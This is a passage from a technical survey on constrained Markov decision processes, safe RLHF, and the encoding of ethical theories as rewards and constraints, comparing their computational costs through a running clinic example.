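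For $m$ constraints, the number of policy updates grows linearly with $m$, ignoring logarithmic factors, while the best earlier methods needed about $1/\varepsilon$ updates. But the upper bound on samples grows like $1/\varepsilon^4$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^3$ for some of those methods, because each cut requires more accurate estimates. Gladin and colleagues warn that such bounds greatly overestimate the samples needed in practice. Their bound on updates also divides by a constant that the proof sets at about $10^{-7}$, although values around 0.1 usually work. The method suits a robot with three safety limits and a fast, accurate simulator better than one with hundreds of limits and little data.

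### Continuous states

Position, speed and blood pressure vary continuously, so no finite table can list all their values. *Finite-State Approximations to Discounted and Average Cost Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Saldi, 2018) replaces continuous states with a finite grid. Each original state belongs to its nearest grid point, and the costs and transition probabilities at that point are averages over the states that belong to it. The planner solves the resulting finite constrained MDP and applies its policy to the original states.

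As the grid becomes finer, the optimal value of the finite model approaches that of the original. For discounted problems, Saldi's proof requires bounded ranges of states and actions, costs and transitions that vary continuously, and some policy that satisfies the constraints with slack. Proving that the policies also become nearly optimal requires the stronger condition that nearby states lead to almost the same probabilities for every set of next states. A robot that always moves exactly one metre doesn't meet this condition, because from two starting points a millimetre apart it ends up at two different points with certainty, so the distributions don't overlap. Random variation in the length of the step would fix this.

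The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of measurements, as does the number of cells used to check safety certificates. Grids are therefore practical for a thermostat or a simple vehicle, but not for a robot that acts on camera images.

### Evidence from robots and language models

In 2019 Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots pursue goals while avoiding hazards. In their tests, learning methods that adjust the penalty for safety violations kept them close to the allowed limit but earned much less reward than unconstrained methods. Constrained Policy Optimization earned more reward than the penalty methods but often exceeded the limit.

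Language models can be treated in the same way, with the prompt as the state and the whole reply as the action. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce replies that score highly on a reward model, which is trained on people's comparisons of replies. In 2023 Josef Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF, which learns separate scores for helpfulness and harm, caps the average harm score and adjusts a single penalty weight on harm (the Lagrange multiplier) during training. Over three rounds of training that started from Alpaca-7B, the share of harmful replies on their test prompts fell from about 53% to about 2.5%.

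Methods of this kind also penalise departures from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If $R$ is the helpfulness score, $C$ the harm score and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the ideal policy at price $\lambda$ is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{R(x,y)-\lambda\,C(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

for prompt $x$ and reply $y$. Like the entropy bonus, the penalty gives each price a single best policy. A real network only approximates it, because training the network is not a convex problem.

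Li and colleagues tested their optimistic method on a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, using the reward and harm models from Safe RLHF and about 27,000 training and 3,000 test prompts. The only constraint was on the average harm score. The optimistic method met this constraint and kept a competitive reward, while the ordinary primal-dual method ended training with worse safety scores. On the test prompts, the optimistic method was better on both helpfulness and safety.

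This is good evidence that optimism helps when the step sizes are badly chosen, since Li and colleagues deliberately made them large enough to destabilise the ordinary method. It is weaker evidence that optimism beats a well-tuned version of that method. They also evaluated the replies with the same learned models that had guided training, and reported average scores instead of the share of harmful replies. Because they compared only the two constrained methods, the experiment doesn't show how much the constraint reduced helpfulness.

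### A limit on the average and a single reply

Suppose a positive harm score means a reply is harmful, a negative score means it is safe, and the average score must be at most zero. If 99 replies score −1 and one scores +50, the average is −0.49, so the model meets the limit despite one extremely harmful reply. If scores can be as low as −10, the limit guarantees only that at most half of all replies score +10 or more.

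Scoring harmful replies 1 and all others 0 gives a more useful limit. An average of at most 0.01 then means the scorer flags at most 1% of replies. But this percentage depends on the mix of prompts. If one kind of request makes up 0.1% of the prompts, the model can answer it harmfully every time and use only a tenth of the 1% limit. A user who sends only such requests would get a harmful reply every time.

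The scorer also makes mistakes. If it misses one harmful reply in five, a flagged rate of 1% corresponds to a true rate of up to 1.25%. This figure assumes that the miss rate stays the same, but training may raise it by favouring the harmful replies that the scorer misses.

No finite penalty can turn a limit on the average harm score into a limit on every reply's score. In the formula for the ideal policy, a harm penalty of ten times $\beta$ divides a reply's relative odds by about 22,000, but the probability never reaches zero. Li and colleagues' analysis assumes that every available reply keeps a positive probability. To enforce a limit on every reply, a designer needs a separate filter that withholds any reply whose score is too high. The filter ensures that every reply the user sees meets the limit on the learned score, but it still lets through harmful replies that the scorer rates as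 safe.

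## Ethical theories written as objectives and constraints

Moral philosophers have long disagreed about whether acting well means producing the best results or following certain rules regardless of the results. A constrained MDP can represent both views, with results in the reward and rules in the constraints, and several research groups have used it to formalize whole ethical theories. Each formalization leaves out part of the theory, and sometimes that omission makes the problem easy to solve.

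### Total welfare as a reward

Utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill judged actions by the total happiness they produce. Utilitarianism is the easiest theory to translate into objectives and constraints. The reward is the welfare that an action adds, summed over everyone it affects, and the right policy has the highest value. In the clinic, that policy treats all of group A and none of group B.

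John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons. Someone may reasonably accept pain today for a larger gain next year, but a gain for a patient from A does nothing for a patient from B. A summed reward treats the two exchanges alike. It also needs a common scale for every kind of harm. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) points out that if an injury scores −10 and a death −100, ten injuries are as bad as a death, and calls this counterintuitive.

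Discounting also distorts utilitarianism by giving later benefits less weight. Henry Sidgwick and many later utilitarians thought that the date of a person's happiness makes no difference to its value. Long-run averages avoid this problem but give no weight to anything that happens only in a finite period.

### Duties as forbidden actions

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick described rights as side constraints, which limit what a person may do in pursuit of any goal. If rights violations were instead something to minimise, a person would have to violate someone's rights whenever that prevented two violations by others. A duty to minimise killings would therefore require some killings that a duty not to kill forbids.

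The way the designer writes the duty determines whether a constrained MDP captures this difference. Suppose a robot can injure one person today to prevent a fault that would otherwise make it injure two people tomorrow. If each injury carries a penalty, the robot injures the one person. A limit of zero injuries in every run rules out every policy. Only a ban on the action, $\rho(s,\text{injure})=0$ in today's state $s$, makes the robot refuse. This version is also the easiest to compute, because the planner deletes the action. A ban on every state in which somebody is injured would be a different duty, since the robot would also have to prevent injuries that other people cause.

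The main difficulty with absolute bans is risk. Every car journey has some chance of killing someone, so a duty never to risk a death would forbid driving. In 2006, Frank Jackson and Michael Smith examined the obvious remedy, which is to forbid only actions whose risk exceeds some threshold. If the threshold is 1%, two journeys with a risk of 0.6% each are permissible, but a plan to make both is not, because their combined risk is about 1.2%. The verdict depends on whether one judges the journeys separately or together. A limit on the probability of causing a death over the whole run resolves this, but it would allow a driver who was careful in the morning to be reckless in the afternoon. Such a limit is also much harder to plan for than a ban on single actions.

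W. D. Ross argued in *The Right and the Good* (1930) that people have several basic duties, such as keeping promises and helping others, and that any of them may give way to a weightier one. A designer can assign a penalty to neglecting each duty and cap the average total penalty, which adds a single linear constraint. But fixed penalties set the duties' relative weights in advance, whereas Ross thought that no general formula could rank the duties and that people must judge each case.

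### Contractualism and the worst-off

As Karol Wołk explains, T. M. Scanlon's contractualism requires moral principles to be justifiable to others on grounds that no one could reasonably reject. The usual way to write this as an objective is to maximise the outcome of the worst-off party, assuming that this party has the strongest objection. That objective is closer to Rawls's difference principle, which permits inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off. Rawls intended the principle for a society's basic institutions, not for single decisions. John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that maximising the worst outcome can require enormous sacrifices from everyone else for a tiny gain to one person.

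The translation also loses the comparison between alternatives. Whether someone can reasonably reject a principle depends partly on what they would have had under another one. Suppose each group's complaint is the gap between its average outcome and the best it could have had within the clinic's capacity of 0.5. The complaints are then $1-p_A$ for A and $0.6\,(1-p_B)$ for B. Treating 62.5% of A and 37.5% of B minimises the larger complaint and makes both complaints 0.375. Maximising the worst outcome reverses these rates, to 37.5% of A and 62.5% of B. A linear programme can compute either policy, so tractability gives no reason to prefer one reading to the other.

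### Virtue as an exemplar's conduct

In *On Virtue Ethics* (1999), Rosalind Hursthouse defined a right action as what a virtuous person would characteristically do in the circumstances. A designer can turn this into a linear constraint by allowing only actions that a chosen exemplar took in the same state, or into a convex constraint by capping the distance between the agent's occupancy measure and the exemplar's. The designer can also infer a reward that would explain the exemplar's behaviour and train the agent on it.

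Aristotle would not have accepted such copying as virtue. He thought that people act virtuously only if they know what they are doing, choose the action for its own sake and act from a settled character. An occupancy measure records how often an agent takes each action in each state, but not why. It also does not show what the agent would do in states it never reaches, and courage depends partly on what someone would do in an emergency that never comes.

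An imperfect agent may need to act differently from a perfect one. In 2003, Robert Johnson gave the example of a habitual liar who writes down each lie to stop lying, which an honest person has no reason to do. Similarly, a robot with poor brakes should drive more slowly than an exemplary driver with good ones.

### Whether every rule can become a reward

Some philosophers argue that the contrast between rules and results is superficial, because any moral theory can be restated as one about promoting the best outcome. To restate a theory this way, which is known as consequentialising, they start with the actions it permits. They count everything the theory treats as relevant to permissibility as part of the outcome, including who acted and whether they broke a promise. They then rank outcomes so that the permissible actions are exactly those with the best outcomes. James Dreier defended a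 version of this argument in 1993.

For a duty not to kill, the ranking of outcomes has to depend on who is choosing, since each person must treat one killing they commit as worse than two committed by others. It also has to depend on when the choice is made, or the robot would injure one person today to avoid injuring two tomorrow. Campbell Brown replied in 2011 that a theory with a different ranking for each person no longer tells everyone to maximise the good. Brown added that theories with dilemmas in which every option is wrong can't be written as maximising the good either, because maximising always permits the best available option.

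The same method works for a single policy in an MDP. A designer can give a reward of 1 for the required action in each state and 0 for every other action. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that such a reward can make any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state optimal. But the designer must already know the right action in every state, so the reward doesn't help find it.

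Rewards become less flexible when a theory permits several policies. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, consider three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of runs. They prove that for each, there are tasks that no reward based on states and actions can express. One of their examples is to choose each of two actions in exactly one of two states. In the clinic, this would be a rule to specialise in one group, no matter which. Under any reward,

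$$V(\text{only A})+V(\text{only B})=V(\text{everybody})+V(\text{nobody}),$$

because each side contains the same four decisions: treat A, defer A, treat B and defer B. The two specialist policies therefore cannot both be better than both of the others.

Constraints can pick out sets of policies that no single reward can. For example, if the clinic must treat patients on exactly half of all days, the only deterministic policies that qualify are "only A" and "only B". *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves more generally that several rewards together can characterise any set of deterministic policies.

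Abel and colleagues also give a polynomial-time test for whether any reward can express a set of acceptable policies. The algorithm computes the occupancy measures of these policies and of every policy that differs from one of them in a single action. It then solves a linear programme for rewards that make the acceptable policies equally good and better than these neighbours by the largest possible margin. If the margin is zero, no reward works. The problem becomes NP-hard if the reward may take only a limited number of values. In their experiments on random environments, mostly with four states and three actions, some tasks were inexpressible under almost every setting, and the share of inexpressible tasks rose as the acceptable policies became less alike.

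Skalse and Abate set a stricter standard, requiring the reward to rank all policies correctly. They reason that learning algorithms seldom find the exact optimum, so the ranking of imperfect policies matters too. They prove that a single reward can combine several objectives by this standard only if it is a weighted sum of them. They compare this result to Harsanyi's 1955 theorem that, under certain conditions, social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities.

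The clinic example shows why other rankings cannot be expressed as rewards. Under any reward, the value of an even mixture of two policies is halfway between their values. "Only A" and "only B" each leave one group with nothing, while an even mixture of them gives the groups 0.5 and 0.3. A designer who cares most about the worst-off group must therefore rank the mixture above both policies, but there is no reward under which the mixture has a higher value than both.

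*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) emphasises that the limits in Abel and colleagues' work apply to rewards defined on the same states as the transition probabilities. Adding memory to the state can remove some of these limits. If the state records which group the clinic chose first, the rule to specialise can be written as a penalty for every departure from that choice. Memory doesn't help with the worst-off group criterion, because that criterion compares averages over runs, and mixing policies still averages their rewards.

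Another kind of rule concerns what could happen, whether or not it does. Skalse and Abate's example is "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". Some moral ideals have this form. Philip Pettit, for instance, argues that people are unfree if a master could interfere with them at will, even if the master never does. If the environment is known, a designer can work out which states allow a return and reward the agent accordingly. But no single reward expresses the rule in every environment, so an agent trained on a reward designed for a simulator may break the rule in a building whose doors differ from the simulator's.

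### Moral constraints for a self-driving car

The most direct use of the constrained MDP is by Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (2021). The reward covers only the task, here a quick drive across a city, and a separate constraint covers the ethics. They offer three versions:

- **Divine command theory**, on which an action is wrong if a divine entity forbids it, becomes a list of forbidden states. The car may not take any action that could lead to one.
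- **Ross's duties** become penalties for neglect, with a cap on the expected total.
- **Virtue ethics** becomes a set of exemplary drives. The car may take an action only if an exemplar took it in the same state.

All three constraints are linear in the occupancy measure, so a linear programme finds the best permitted policy. Svegliato and colleagues leave Kantian ethics to future work. One obstacle is that Kant's test depends on what would happen if everyone acted on the same principle, whereas an MDP has one agent and fixed transition probabilities. If everyone adopted the car's policy, traffic would change with the policy, so the flow constraints would no longer be linear.

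In simulations, they measured the price of morality, the value lost compared with the best unconstrained policy. The table shows it for three journeys:

| Ethical constraint | Journey 1 | Journey 2 | Journey 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden: speeding | 14.55% | 15.33% | 20.12% |
| Forbidden: speeding, and normal speed among many pedestrians | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
| Duties, strictest cap | 16.07% | 16.52% | 24.30% |
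| Duties, loosest cap | 7.91% | 7.15% | 18.87% |
| Exemplars: cautious drivers | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
| Exemplars: cautious drivers who also avoid highways and crowded places | 40.89% | 94.43% | 30.28% |

The second and fifth rows are identical. Once the designer has decided which speeds are acceptable, the loss in performance is the same whether a god forbids the other speeds or a good driver avoids them. The experiment therefore measures how much particular driving rules reduce performance, and provides little evidence about the ethical theories those rules are named after.

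Svegliato and colleagues also asked seven experts in planning and robotics to enforce a moral requirement in two ways. Using the framework of duties, all seven produced an optimal policy that met the requirement, in 24 minutes on average. When they had to change the reward instead, they took 45 minutes, and most of their policies either were too slow or broke the requirement. This supports keeping ethics separate from the task, but the sample was small and the requirement suited the framework. The requirement allowed one minor violation on average, which is the kind of limit that a cap on expected penalties expresses.

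### Least harm first

A constraint can leave the agent with no permitted policy at all. Stojanovski, Bourdache and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Markov Decision Processes with Moral Worth as Rewards*, avoid this by ranking policies instead. The designer labels moral values as good, bad or neutral (prudence is good, greed is bad) and states which of them each transition promotes or demotes. The reward then has four parts: good caused, harm caused, good undone and harm repaired. The agent first minimises

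$$\text{harm caused}-\text{harm repaired}+\epsilon\times\text{harm repaired},$$

where $\epsilon$ is between 0 and 1. Among the policies that do best on this score, it chooses those that do the most good, using a similar formula.

The last term prevents an agent from cancelling a harm completely by repairing it. In their example, one policy causes one harm, another causes two and repairs one, and a third causes two, repairs none and does the most good. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the policies score 1, 1.1 and 2, so the third comes last despite the good it does.

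This short paper contains no experiments. An earlier version, *Processus de décision markoviens éthiques* (Stojanovski, Bourdache and colleagues, 2023), solves the model with a variant of value iteration, a standard method for ordinary MDPs. It also re-creates divine command theory, Ross's duties and virtue ethics within the model, and measures the value lost in a driving task. If the car has a destination, reaching it quickly ranks third, after avoiding harm and doing good. Each stage has an ordinary additive reward, so the ranking adds little computational difficulty.

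However, the strict order can rule out beneficial actions because of very small risks. Suppose each treatment at the clinic has a one-in-a-million chance of injuring the patient, and deferring a patient counts as causing no harm. Treating nobody then causes the least harm, so the strict order selects that policy however much good treatment would do. A designer can avoid this by counting deferral as a harm too, but must then decide how it compares with an injury, which is the trade-off the ranking was meant to avoid.

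By Skalse and Abate's theorem, no single reward can represent the ranking, but in a known finite model, maximising a single reward can still produce the ranking's best policy. Such a model has finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a smallest nonzero difference in harm between any two of them. If the weight on harm is large enough for this difference to outweigh any gain in good, maximising the weighted sum gives the same result as the ranking. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, also keep ethical and individual objectives separate at first. They formalise the moral values and then design an environment for the agent to learn in.

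Kolker and colleagues allow several ethical theories to disagree within one model. In their main example, Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin, could steal some from his neighbour Carla. For each possible outcome of a policy, they check whether another policy would have turned out better and was also the better choice beforehand. They then add up the probabilities of the outcomes where both are true, and choose the policy with the lowest total.

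In a simple version, waiting scores 0.84 because Hal dies with that probability if he waits and stealing has the higher expected welfare. Stealing scores 1 because it breaks a rule against theft in every outcome, so the method recommends waiting, which has the lower score. In a larger version with 20 steps, the method recommends stealing, which scores 0.109 without the rule against theft and 0.237 with it. If Carla's life is given strict priority, the method recommends waiting. The method always returns a policy, even in a dilemma, but it first has to find every policy that no other policy beats on all counts. Most of these tests had only eight such policies, but larger problems can have exponentially many.

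### Checking a plan against a moral principle

The models described so far list every state. Planning software for robots usually uses compact models instead and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, define several moral principles for such plans and study how hard it is to check whether a plan obeys them. In their model, actions have known effects, and the designer gives each action and each fact a moral value.

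They illustrate the principles with two versions of the trolley problem. In the first, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever that diverts it towards one person. In the second, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path.

| Principle | When a plan is permissible | Pull the lever? | Push the man? | Checking a plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
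| Deontology | No action is bad in itself | yes | no | linear time |
| Utilitarianism | No reachable final state is better | yes | yes | PSPACE-complete |
| Do no harm | Leaving out actions would not avoid any final harm | no | no | co-NP-complete |
| Asimov's first law | No other plan would avoid any final harm | no | no | PSPACE-complete |
| Double effect | Harm is only a side effect, and the good outweighs it | yes | no | co-NP-complete |

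Checking a plan against deontology only requires reading one label per action, but the designer has already made the moral judgments in those labels by deciding that pushing is bad in itself and pulling a lever is not. Checking a plan against utilitarianism requires showing that no reachable final state is better, which is as hard as planning itself. Checking it against Asimov's law is hard for the same reason. In both trolley cases, the law forbids even doing nothing, because someone dies whom another plan would have saved.

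A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a proof that a computer can verify in polynomial time, as every "yes" answer does in NP. For the do-no-harm principle, the proof is a list of actions whose omission would have avoided a harm. Finding such a list can require testing combinations of actions, because if either of two actions is sufficient to cause a death, only omitting both prevents it. Each further action in the plan doubles the number of combinations to consider.

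The principle of double effect has five conditions: the actions must not be bad in themselves, the agent must intend something good, the agent must intend nothing bad, no harm may be a means to the goal, and the good must outweigh the harm. Most of these are easy to check. The fourth is harder because it requires working out whether the plan would still succeed without its harmful effects. Pulling the lever in the trolley problem meets this condition because the diverted trolley would miss the five people even if nobody stood on the other track. The model treats whatever goal the designer has written down as the agent's intention, which is a very thin account of intention. According to Wołk, Scanlon rejects the absolutist version of double effect, in which permissibility depends only on the agent's intention.

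Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, write moral values as temporal logic formulas and rank them by priority. Their example is a robot that delivers blood in a hospital and finds someone in its way. It can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound a loud horn, which is annoying and, near the operating theatre, dangerous. Avoiding danger always comes first. For a routine delivery, avoiding annoyance comes before speed, so the robot asks the person to move. For an urgent one, the designer reverses these two priorities and the robot sounds its horn, unless it is near the theatre.

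A moral conflict exists if no plan satisfies all the values, and Grandi and colleagues prove that detecting one is PSPACE-complete. They prove the same for deciding whether a given plan is the best available, and for deciding whether a given set of values can be satisfied together but not with any other value added. Comparing two given plans takes only polynomial time, because a program can simulate both and check each formula. The priorities also make the result easy to explain, since the values at a single priority level always decide the comparison. An engineer can therefore tell a surgeon why the robot asked instead of sounding its horn, even if nobody has been able to rule out a better third plan.

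## Comparing the computational costs of ethical theories

In Lindner and colleagues' model, checking a plan against deontology took linear time, while checking it against utilitarianism was PSPACE-complete. This fits a common view that following rules takes less computation than weighing outcomes. Other studies reach different conclusions, mostly because they test the theories on different tasks. When the task and model are the same, the form of a theory's objectives and constraints is a better predictor of how much computation it requires than whether it concerns rules or outcomes.

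### Estimates that disagree

In *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, Reynolds (2005) defined a condition that an action must satisfy under each of three ethical theories, then analysed how long satisfying each condition takes. Hedonism had the lowest complexity. Consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, and deontology fell into equivalent complexity classes. In *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, Stenseke and Balkenius report that both took exponential time in the worst case, and point out that this conflicts with Lindner and colleagues' finding.

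The two results can both be right because they concern different problems. Lindner and colleagues' checker only has to read a label on each action. A duty like "do nothing that will lead to a death" comes with no such label, so an agent applying it has to predict the consequences of its actions, just as it would to forecast welfare.

Miles Brundage's 2014 review of the limits of machine ethics cites an estimate that weighing outcomes takes on the order of $MN^L$ computational steps, for $M$ available actions, $N$ agents and a horizon of $L$ time steps. With ten actions and five agents, a horizon of 10 requires about 98 million computational steps, and a horizon of 20 requires about 950 trillion.

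This kind of growth comes from evaluating every possible sequence of events separately. Many sequences lead to the same state, so a planner who works backwards from the end can handle each state just once per step. With 100 states, ten actions and 20 steps, that takes about two million operations, and doubling the horizon doubles that number. The number of states can still grow exponentially with the number of people, but that growth affects any theory whose verdicts depend on everyone's condition, including a theory of duties.

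Svegliato and colleagues give worst-case operation counts for checking one policy against each of their three ethical constraints. For $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, the counts are

$$2|S||A||F|,\qquad 3|S|^2|A||\Delta|+1,\qquad |S||A|\,(1+3L|M|),$$

where $|F|$ is the number of forbidden states, $|\Delta|$ the number of duties, and $|M|$ the number of exemplary runs, each at most $L$ steps long. With 1,000 states, five actions, 100 forbidden states, three duties and 50 exemplary runs of 20 steps, checking takes about 1 million operations for divine commands, 45 million for duties and 15 million for virtue. With only two exemplary runs, virtue needs about 600,000 and becomes the cheapest. The order therefore depends on the length of the designer's lists.

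### Stenseke's survey

Stenseke collected complexity results for problems that arise under consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, and found intractable problems under all three.

The simplest source of difficulty for consequentialism is combining actions. An agent that chooses one of $n$ actions evaluates $n$ outcomes, and one that chooses up to two evaluates about $n^2$. If any set of actions is possible and each set has its own value, the agent must consider $2^n-1$ sets, and far more plans if the order matters. Ten actions give 1,023 sets and 9,864,100 ordered plans. Predicting the effects of an action can also be NP-hard, even approximately.

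Deontology can require hard computation, even though looking up a rule takes almost no time. Reasoning in many logics of obligation, knowledge and time is PSPACE-complete or harder. Finding the rule that is best for the worst-off person can be NP-hard if the rule must be one that self-interested people would all follow. For virtue ethics, the survey focuses on how much experience an agent needs to learn good conduct. Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, which is right if "perfect" means solving every possible case exactly in limited time.

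The survey does not rank the theories, and Stenseke warns that comparing deontology with consequentialism may mislead, because the result depends on what one takes each theory to require. For example, the problem of combining actions takes exponential time only if the value of a combination doesn't follow from the values of its parts, as at the salad bar. Rules can be just as unstructured. A hospital that lists every combination of thirty drugs separately needs about a billion entries, whether they record benefits or prohibitions.

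### Turning calculations into rules

Stenseke and Balkenius ran an experiment to measure how much computation different algorithms needed. Their simulated agents repeatedly faced ten situations, each with several possible actions. The actions' values were drawn at random between −40 and +40, and the agents did not know them at first. One algorithm tried every action, then compared all the recorded values each time the situation came up. A second settled for the first action it found with a positive value. A third worked like the first until it found the best action, then saved a rule to take that action whenever the situation came up.

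The algorithm that saved rules reached the same optimal values as the first with a twentieth of the computation. It chose each rule for its results, so although Stenseke and Balkenius describe the rules as deontological, the experiment compares a consequentialist agent that stores its answers with one that works them out again. The saving also depends on repetition. If working out an answer takes 20 units of computation and looking it up takes 1, a situation that occurs once takes 20 units, while one that occurs a hundred times averages about 1.2 units per occurrence. If the values change, the agent has to work out its rules again.

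The second algorithm was also much faster than the first, although both were consequentialist, because it accepted any satisfactory action instead of looking for the best.

### *Bounded Morality*

The most ambitious comparison is by Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*. They treat ethical theories as strategies for an agent with a limited budget for computation. The agent decides how finely to represent the people its actions affect and how far ahead to look. Breadth $b$ is the number of people or groups that the agent distinguishes plus the number of interactions between them. Depth $H$ is the number of future steps it simulates. The cost must stay within the budget $B$:

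$$\alpha b+\beta b H^p\le B,$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants and $p\ge1$. The first term is the cost of representing the situation and the second is the cost of simulating it. The greatest possible depth is therefore

$$H_{\max}=\Big(\frac{B}{\beta b}-\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\Big)^{1/p}.$$

If $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $p$ are all 1 and the budget is 1,000, an agent with a breadth of 10 can look 99 steps ahead, and one with a breadth of 100 can look only 9 steps ahead. The frontier is the curve formed by such pairs of breadth and depth. Kanwal and colleagues suggest that people with the same values may disagree because they choose different points on it.

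They then assign each theory to a region:

| Theory | Breadth | Depth | How it evaluates or restricts plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | high | moderate | adds up everyone's welfare |
| Deontology | moderate | moderate | excludes plans that break a rule |
| Contractualism | low | high | looks at the person who fares worst |
| Virtue ethics | very low | zero | applies a learned policy |
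| Care ethics | local | moderate | gives weight to close relationships |

Kanwal and colleagues illustrate the framework with a network of five social media users: two extremists, two moderates and a connector who links them. A moderator can sanction any of them. A sanction makes the user less polarised at once but causes resentment, which spreads and fades slowly. The value of each option depends on how far ahead the moderator looks (higher is better):

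| Sanction | 2 steps | 10 steps | Unlimited future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | −0.765 | −1.304 | −1.348 |
| Both extremists | −0.297 | **−0.581** | **−0.634** |
| Both extremists and the connector | **−0.088** | −0.715 | −0.955 |

A moderator who looks two steps ahead also sanctions the connector, because this quickly limits the spread of polarisation. But the connector's resentment eventually affects the whole network, making the outcome worse by about 0.32. Too little breadth can lead to the same loss. A moderator who groups the connector with the extremists and must treat them all alike cannot sanction only the extremists, however far ahead the moderator looks.

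The example supports the claim that an agent with the right values can still make a bad decision if its horizon is short or its categories are coarse. But every moderator in the example maximises the same total welfare, so it compares versions of one theory and provides no evidence for the table of theories.

That table is mostly a set of assumptions. Kanwal and colleagues choose a breadth and a depth for each theory, and those choices determine the formula's ranking. They are open about this, calling the mappings "deliberately schematic" and the regions "conceptual caricatures", and they say the framework does not decide between the theories. Deontology's position is uncertain even within the paper, which gives it moderate depth in one place and puts it near the low-depth region in another.

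The formula behind the frontier also omits the only way they claim deontology reduces computation. In their general model, the computation needed to simulate a plan is multiplied by the number of plans the agent has to compare, and rules reduce that number by excluding some plans. The formula leaves out this factor for simplicity, so under it a utilitarian and a deontologist with the same breadth and depth need exactly the same amount of computation.

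Looking further ahead takes more computation only for an agent that simulates the future step by step. In an MDP with a list of states, solving one system of linear equations gives the value of a policy over an unlimited future. In the moderation example, polarisation and resentment change linearly and welfare is quadratic, so a computer can also find the exact long-run value of any sanction by solving 55 linear equations. An agent concerned for the worst-off person can still take a broad view, since a linear programme can maximise the lowest average outcome among a thousand groups.

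Virtue ethics gets a depth of zero because a virtuous agent acts from habit. As Kanwal and colleagues acknowledge, this moves the computation into learning, but their formula counts only the cost of acting. A standard result that Stenseke cites shows how large the missing part can be. If an agent considers $|\mathcal H|$ possible rules and one of them describes the exemplar's conduct exactly, then

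$$n=\frac1\varepsilon\ln\frac{|\mathcal H|}{\delta}$$

examples are enough to find a rule that errs in at most a share $\varepsilon$ of cases, with probability at least $1-\delta$.

Suppose a clinic records thirty yes-or-no facts about each patient, and a trainee wants to copy a good doctor's decisions with 95% accuracy and 95% confidence. If the doctor treats exactly those patients for whom certain facts are true and certain others are false, there are $3^{30}$ possible rules, and 720 examples are enough. If the doctor's judgment could follow any pattern at all, the formula gives about 15 billion examples. The number of examples needed to acquire a virtue therefore depends on the form of the disposition, just as the computation needed to pursue good outcomes depends on the form of the values.

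### What a fair comparison keeps fixed

Ethical theories must be given the same model in the same encoding, or differences in computational difficulty may come from the set-up rather than the theories. Lindner and colleagues do this, but their compact encoding makes any question about all reachable outcomes hard. If the model instead lists every state, one can check whether a policy maximises total benefit by solving a linear program for the optimal value and comparing it with the policy's value. Checking whether the policy obeys a ban on one action is simpler, but both checks take polynomial time.

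The theories being compared should also count the same people. Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, extend the MDP approach to theories that need a moral community, the set of those who count morally. A theory that considers ten moral patients will usually need less computation than one that considers ten thousand, but this difference comes from the number of patients.

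A fair comparison must also use the same task for each theory, rather than compare the time needed to check one action against a rule with the time needed to find the best of all plans. Even if a duty requires only a permitted plan, not the best one, this makes little difference for linear programmes. Combining a programme with its dual and requiring the two objectives to be equal turns the search for the best solution into a search for any permitted one. Finding a policy that meets an arbitrary list of linear duties is therefore about as hard as finding the best policy.

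A comparison should also hold every theory to the same standard of exactness and allow the same class of policies for each, including any use of randomisation or memory. In the clinic with a capacity of 0.5, a planner restricted to deterministic policies that depend only on today's patient can still achieve the highest total benefit by treating only group A. But every such policy within capacity leaves at least one group with nothing, so under this restriction, prioritising the worst-off group cannot improve its outcome.

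A comparison should also include the cost of training and of gathering information. If preparation costs $T$, each decision costs $u$ and the agent makes $n$ decisions, the average cost per decision is

$$\frac{T}{n}+u.$$

Suppose a learned habit takes a million operations to train and one operation per decision to apply, while planning takes 500 operations per decision. The habit takes fewer operations overall only if the agent makes more than about 2,000 decisions. Rules also take work to prepare, because somebody has to decide which actions to forbid. Samples, expert labels and operations are different resources, so reporting them separately is clearer than adding them up.

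Worst-case results should be considered alongside typical cases. Even a polynomial-time method may be too slow for an ambulance. Perrier therefore distinguishes efficient computations, which take polynomial time, from feasible ones, which can be done with the available resources.

### Three theories in one clinic

The clinic with a capacity of 0.5 meets most of these conditions. All three theories use the same list of states, known probabilities and randomised policies, and the task is to find an exact optimum. The first theory maximises total benefit. The second imposes a duty never to defer a patient from group B and otherwise maximises benefit. The third maximises the benefit of the worse-off group.

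| Theory | Rate for A | Rate for B | Benefit to A per day | Benefit to B per day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total benefit | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Duty to B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Worse-off group | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.375 |

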